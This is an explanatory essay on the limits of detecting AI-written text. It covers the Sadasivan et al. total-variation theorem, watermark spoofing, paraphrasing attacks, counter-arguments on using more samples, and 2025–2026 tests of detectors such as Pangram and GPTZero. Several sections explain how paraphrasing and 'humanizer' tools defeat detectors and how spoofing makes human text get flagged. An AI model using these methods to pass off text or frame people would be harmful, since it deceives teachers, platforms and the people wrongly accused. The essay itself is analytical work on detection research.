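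Pang and colleagues therefore suggest using a robust watermark and a signature together. If both are valid, the text is exactly what the model produced. If only the watermark is valid, the text may be genuine output that somebody corrected or falsified, or it may be entirely forged, and the company would need other evidence to tell which.

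## The paper's wider claim that detection has a limit

The spoofing attack targets a watermark, which a company can replace, but Sadasivan et al. also made a claim about every possible detector of AI text. They proved that the overlap between human and AI writing limits how accurate a detector can be, and predicted that this limit would fall as language models improved. The proof is short and correct, but the evidence for the prediction is much weaker.

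### The theorem

The theorem uses total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If 20% of human essays and 50% of AI essays contain the phrase "in conclusion", TV is at least 0.3, and higher if some other feature separates the two groups better. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no text could come from both.

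A detector flagging a text is also an event. Its probability is the true positive rate for AI texts and the false positive rate for human ones, so the two rates can't differ by more than TV:

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, inside a square with sides of length 1. The inequality keeps this curve below a line that starts at height TV on the left edge and climbs at 45 degrees to the top. The corner of the square above the line is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. No detector can have more than the remaining area:

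AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. For TV = 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125, or 0.875.

A teacher who might accuse a student needs a detector with a low false positive rate, which an AUROC of 0.875 does not guarantee. Catching 90% of AI texts while flagging 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89, the difference between the two rates. At TV = 0.5, a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 51% of AI texts.

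| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI texts caught at 1% false positives | Lowest possible average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% | 5.5% |

The figures in the last column come from a standard formula, ½(1 − TV), which applies when half the texts are AI-written. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) uses the formula for the same problem.

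Even a perfect detector may not reach the AUROC ceiling. If the evidence in human and AI texts follows two bell curves of the same width with TV = 0.5, the best possible AUROC is about 0.83, which is below the ceiling. Sadasivan et al. constructed other examples that reach the ceiling exactly, so the formula can't be tightened for all cases.

### Does TV fall as models improve?

The theorem holds for any two distributions. Predicting that detection will get harder also requires showing that better models produce text with a lower total variation distance from human writing.

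Nobody can calculate the total variation distance (TV) for real text, because that would require knowing the probability of every possible passage. Sadasivan et al. estimated it by training a classifier to tell web text from the output of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that comes in four sizes. They chose the threshold that gave the largest difference between true and false positive rates, then measured that difference on new texts of 25 to 100 tokens. The estimates fell as the GPT-2 models got larger.

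They repeated this with three GPT-3 models, Ada, Babbage and Curie, in rising order of ability. On web text, Curie had the lowest estimate at every length, but Babbage broke the trend with higher estimates than Ada. On scientific abstracts, the estimates fell as ability rose at most lengths. The 2025 version adds a toy experiment in which small neural networks learned to imitate artificial text, and the larger ones consistently imitated it more closely.

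The researchers acknowledge that their real-text estimates give only a lower bound on TV, since a better classifier might find a larger difference. Showing that detection can't be very accurate would require an upper bound. The falling estimates show that one kind of classifier did worse against larger models, but a better one might not have.

The texts were also very short. TV usually rises as a text gets longer, and it can't fall, because a detector can always ignore the extra words. Low estimates at 100 tokens are therefore weak evidence about a 1,000-word essay. The models were also trained mainly to continue text as a human writer would. Developers train chat assistants further to give answers that people rate highly, which can move their style away from ordinary human writing.

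The paper's theorem stayed the same, but its wording changed over time, and the later wording fits the evidence better. The June 2023 version called the theorem an "impossibility result", and its abstract said that the best detector might do only "marginally better than a random classifier" against a sufficiently advanced model. The same version also said that detection would not necessarily become that bad. By 2025, the paper had renamed its "Computational Impossibility Result" a "Computational Hardness Result", and its conclusion presented as a hypothesis that reliable detection "would get harder as LLMs get more powerful".

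### Watermarks, paraphrasing and forgery

The theorem allows for accurate detection of watermarked text. A watermarked model often writes passages with so many green tokens that a person would almost never match them by chance, so TV can be close to 1. Sadasivan et al. acknowledge this and apply the theorem to watermarked text only after someone has paraphrased it.

The comparison is then between a program's and people's rewordings of the same passage. If the total variation distance between these is 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of the human versions can catch at most 21% of the program's. How low the distance gets depends on how much of the original wording survives.

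In the paper's experiments, repeated paraphrasing cut watermark detection from 99.3% to 9.7% at a 1% false positive rate. The June 2023 version had reported a smaller fall, from 99% to 15% after five rounds. But human raters judged only 61% of the fifth-round versions to be equivalent or nearly equivalent in meaning to the original. In one published example with a different paraphrasing model, Ireland's under-19 women's football team became Northern Ireland's, and its win over Bulgaria became a win over Spain.

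The watermark's developers had better detection results after a single round of machine paraphrasing. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, they report an AUROC above 0.85 for texts of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts that were 600 tokens long before paraphrasing. When volunteers rewrote passages by hand to remove the watermark, the detector still usually found it after processing about 800 tokens, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

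They argue that paraphrasing mostly increases the amount of text needed for detection, because a longer text can pass the threshold with a smaller share of green tokens. This helps with long documents, but a typical social media post is far too short.

The theorem doesn't cover spoofing either. Total variation compares what people usually write with what a model usually writes, whereas a forger writes one text to trigger a particular detector. That text doesn't have to resemble the model's normal output. The detector flagged the nonsense passage from 2023, which reads like neither a person's writing nor a good model's.

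Two further experiments from 2023 showed that other detectors can be spoofed. One tested a detector that looks for close matches in a record of the model's output. The researchers asked the model to paraphrase 100 human passages, which added the paraphrases to that record, and the detector then flagged all 100 originals. A company that checks a disputed text against its own records could make the same mistake.

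The other experiment tested detectors that rely on statistical signs of AI writing. The researchers took a human passage that a detector had mislabelled as AI-written and added it to the start of other human passages. When thresholds were set to catch 90% of AI texts, this raised the false positive rate of DetectGPT, a well-known detector at the time, from 14.5% to 55.5%. The rate for a simpler detector, based on the probability a language model assigns to the text, rose from 31% to 99.5%. The attack failed against two detectors that OpenAI had trained on labelled examples, which had false positive rates of 1% or less.

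### The objection that more text solves the problem

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but point out that it covers only one sample at a time. Someone investigating a possible bot on social media can read hundreds of its posts. If the samples are independent and all come from the same source, even a small TV is enough, because the evidence adds up. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to:

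(1/TV²) × ln(1/(1 − AUROC))

With TV = 0.1, no detector can exceed an AUROC of 0.595 on a single sample. The formula gives 100 × ln 20, or about 300, as the number of samples needed to reach 0.95. The formula omits an unknown constant factor, so 300 is only a rough guide. In a simple case, where a feature appears in 55% of AI samples and 45% of human ones, counting that feature across about 135 samples would be enough. With TV = 0.01, both sample counts are about 100 times larger.

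Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, with GPT-2 and several newer models. The AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 50% to 90% as the amount of text increased. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer text still improved it.

In another test, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it judged two passages from the same source instead of one. If the scores follow bell curves, doubling the evidence should raise AUROC from 73% to only about 81%, so part of the improvement probably came from how the classifier was trained on pairs.

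Sadasivan et al. replied that sentences in a document are often correlated, so they aren't independent samples. They added that a teacher can't ask a student for several essays per assignment, and that a person may write part of what a bot account posts.

Chakraborty and colleagues had already proved a second theorem for dependent samples. It adds a term to the number of samples needed, and that term grows with the strength of the dependence and the number of samples on the same topic. A longer essay on one subject therefore supplies more sentences but also increases the number needed. Their argument works well for an account with hundreds of posts on different topics, and much less well for one essay. Schnell suggests that a teacher can get better evidence by asking the student to explain the essay's argument or apply it to a new example.

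### Individual style and pseudorandom numbers

The watermark's developers raised two other objections in June 2023, which *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* reports and answers. The first is that there is no single human distribution, because Barack Obama and Donald Trump, for example, write very differently. Sadasivan et al. reply that the theorem doesn't depend on one, because it also applies to one person's writing and a model that imitates that person.

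With this reply, the theorem still holds, but the evidence for the prediction is weaker. A model can be close to the average of many writers and still be far from each of them, just as a text that mixes British and American spelling matches neither country's usage. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 estimates compared models with large collections of human text, so they don't show that a model can pass for a particular student whose earlier essays the teacher has read.

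The other objection is that a language model normally picks tokens with a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. For a given prompt, each seed leads to one text. There are far fewer seeds than possible texts, so a person is extremely unlikely to write one of the texts the model could produce. TV is therefore close to 1, and the theorem's ceiling barely limits detectors.

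Sadasivan et al. agree that TV is then close to 1, but reply that a detector without the seed can't exploit the difference in a reasonable time. They prove that if the generator is cryptographically secure, the original upper bound on detection rises only negligibly for any efficient detector.

This answers the objection for detectors that have only the text. A watermark detector also has the secret key, so it can reconstruct the green lists, which look random to everyone else. It can then measure a difference between watermarked and human text that other detectors can't, so watermarking can work even if a model otherwise writes exactly like a person.

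### What detectors achieved in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests are better evidence than the GPT-2 estimates of whether detection is getting harder. The leading commercial detectors rarely label ordinary human text as AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, on admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, and both had very low false positive rates. The rates were much higher when the researchers also counted the label "mixed" as AI use. For GPTZero, counting that label and accepting less confident verdicts raised the rate about tenfold.

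In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 14.9% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, but some of the authors may have used AI.

Altered text is much harder to classify. When an AI had lightly edited a human-written abstract, Pangram flagged the result 64% to 80% of the time and GPTZero 38% to 49%. Whether a flag is an error depends on whether the reader wants to detect AI authorship or any use of AI. The detectors did worst on abstracts that an AI had rewritten and a "humanizer" (a program that makes AI text look human) had then altered, missing more than 96% of them.

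An earlier test, in *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), had less extreme results. On humanized text from DeepSeek, Copyleaks scored 71%, QuillBot 58% and GPTZero 52%. The two tests used different texts and rewriting methods, so the drop from 52% to under 4% doesn't show a trend.

Paraphrasing also makes some detectors flag more human writing as AI-generated. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors, each set to a 1% false positive rate, on altered human text. After paraphrasing, the rate rose to 14% for Binoculars and 20% for one version of Fast-DetectGPT, but stayed at or below 1% for three others. Some changes that a reader would not notice had a far larger effect, and one made a simple detector flag 98% of human texts. A published false positive rate therefore may not apply to a text that has passed through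 other software.

Only one of these tests compares older and newer AI text with the same detectors. In *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), a detector called Jev had an AUROC of 0.866 on older passages and 0.864 on passages from 2026. By the theorem, an AUROC of 0.864 requires a TV of at least 0.48. AI and human text therefore still differ substantially, but this lower bound is far too small to guarantee that a detector could reach 90% detection at 1% false positives.

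Two other detectors in the same test did much worse. Both rely on perplexity, a method based on the assumption that AI writing is more predictable than human writing. On rewrites by 2026 models, their AUROCs were 0.37 and 0.39, worse than guessing, so the AI versions usually scored as more human than the human originals. The rewriting probably wasn't the cause, because the humanizer in this test made text easier for these two detectors to flag.

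Detection has therefore become harder for some older methods, but these tests don't show the general decline that the 2023 paper predicted. The best commercial detectors still rarely flag ordinary human writing, and Jev did equally well on old and new passages. Deliberate rewriting causes far more missed detections than any measured improvement in the models, and it already did in 2023.
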